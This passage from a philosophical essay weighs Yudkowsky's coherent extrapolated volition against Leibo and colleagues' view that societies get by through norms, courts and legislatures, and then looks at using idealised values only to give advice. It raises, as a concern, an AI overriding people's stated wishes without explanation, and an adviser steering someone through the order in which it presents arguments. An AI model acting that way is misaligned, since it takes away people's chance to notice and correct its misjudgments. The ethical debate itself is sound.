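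The further the values we attribute to people are from the ones they state, the more easily the attribution can be used to justify paternalism. Yudkowsky wrote that if he lost the ability to care about others, he would take a pill to restore it, and that even psychopaths share our moral outlook if they would choose such a pill when fully informed. A commenter asked whether he would tell a gay person that, if fully informed, they would take a pill to change their orientation. Many people have believed something similar. Gay people could hardly refute them by saying they didn't want to change, because the claim was about what they would want if they knew better.

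Yudkowsky took this worry seriously. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he calls himself strongly individualistic and says that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and tried to do things on his behalf. He argued that the builders of an AI should draw on the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species rather than give it their own values, and he thought it unfair to describe this as "declaring total war on the rest of humanity". This approach does stop the builders from simply writing in their opinions, but they still choose the procedure, and he had conceded in 2004 that this choice might have a huge effect on humanity's future.

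Some people may not want their values extrapolated. A questioner in *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* suggests that many people compete for status in ways that make them want to freeze their moral views against further reflection. Yudkowsky's proposal was supposed to extrapolate people's values only as they would wish, so it could not correct these people's errors without violating that condition.

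### Living with disagreement

Leibo and colleagues think it isn't useful to look for a hidden goal that everyone's better self would share. They see a society as people who may disagree fundamentally about values but can live together because they have norms, courts, legislatures and other ways of resolving conflicts. Following the philosopher Michael Walzer, they add that people feel as strongly about the parts of morality specific to their own culture as about the parts that others share, so a morality that could please everyone would leave out much of what each person cares about.

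They also argue that communities differ in which arguments they accept. People keep inventing new ways of reasoning and new ways of rationalising what they already wanted to believe. An outsider who can't assess an argument can't tell which of these it is, and sees only that some people accept it and others don't. Many communities therefore distrust long chains of hypothetical reasoning, which can easily conceal self-interest. The claim "You would agree if you had heard all the arguments" will sound to them like such reasoning, even when it is true.

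Leibo and colleagues' account of coherent extrapolated volition isn't entirely fair. They say it suggests that all moral disagreement comes from misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that our best selves would reject. But Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there was a single moral theory for everyone to find, and he planned for cases where people's wishes don't converge. Leibo and colleagues also discuss his story in which religious terrorists building a superintelligence ask what advice they would give an atheist building one. In their version, the terrorists and the atheist discover that they agree on one extrapolated volition. In the original, the two sides agree only on a procedure, which the terrorists expect to lead everyone to Islam. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether such projects would still have something to fight over.

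Both sides want arrangements that people with different values could accept. They differ over whether the agreement people might reach after more thought should matter now. Leibo and colleagues' strongest point is the practical one that if few wishes would cohere even after more thought, an AI that acted only on coherent wishes would leave most disputes unresolved, and people would still need courts and legislatures.

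But their approach has trouble accounting for moral error. They acknowledge that people once considered slavery appropriate and that what is appropriate isn't always good. A society could have excellent ways of resolving disputes among slaveholders. Leibo and colleagues can reply that a society flourishes only if it also keeps the losers engaged, and slaves plainly weren't engaged. That reply doesn't cover those who can't take part in any negotiation, such as the tormented people who would exist only if someone followed Cindy's rule.

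### Using idealised values only to advise

A compromise is to let predictions about people's idealised values guide what you tell them, but not what you do to them. Bob's friend would phone him, describe the violinist, and then post or return the cheque, as Bob asked. This suits unfound arguments better than most other kinds of idealisation, because a friend can tell Bob an argument in two minutes and let him judge it for himself, whereas nobody can give him a vastly more powerful brain. The call also tests the friend's prediction. If Bob still wants to donate, either the prediction was wrong or Bob is being stubborn, but the friend can follow his decision without settling which.

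An adviser still needs some normative assumptions to choose which arguments to mention, but Bob may notice if those assumptions are bad. The main danger is that advice can become manipulation. If the order in which Bob hears arguments affects his conclusions, an adviser who knows him well could lead him to almost any view using only good arguments. The adviser could reduce this danger by giving him the best arguments on each side, warning him that the order may matter, and letting him return to questions he thought he had settled. Bob might still reach the wrong conclusions, but he would at least know what had influenced him.

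Yudkowsky didn't want his AI to give this kind of advice. He guessed that people would be worse off if it argued with them or even showed them its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies. If they got used to consulting their extrapolated selves, they might one day ask a moral question and learn that those selves knew no way to answer it except by asking. He also denied that the AI's conclusions would have any moral authority, and didn't think he was obliged to change his own opinions to match them. Still, if an AI overrode people without explaining why, they would lose their best chance of noticing that it had misjudged them.

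Advice also takes time, and there may be enough for a phone call before Bob writes a cheque but not while a child is drowning in a pond. If Bob has heard the two arguments in the unlucky order and refuses to wade in, a bystander should pull the child out without stopping to persuade him. The child's life is reason enough, so the bystander doesn't need a theory about what Bob would want on reflection. Yudkowsky similarly said that he would decline to help people get some things even if their extrapolated volitions agreed on wanting them.
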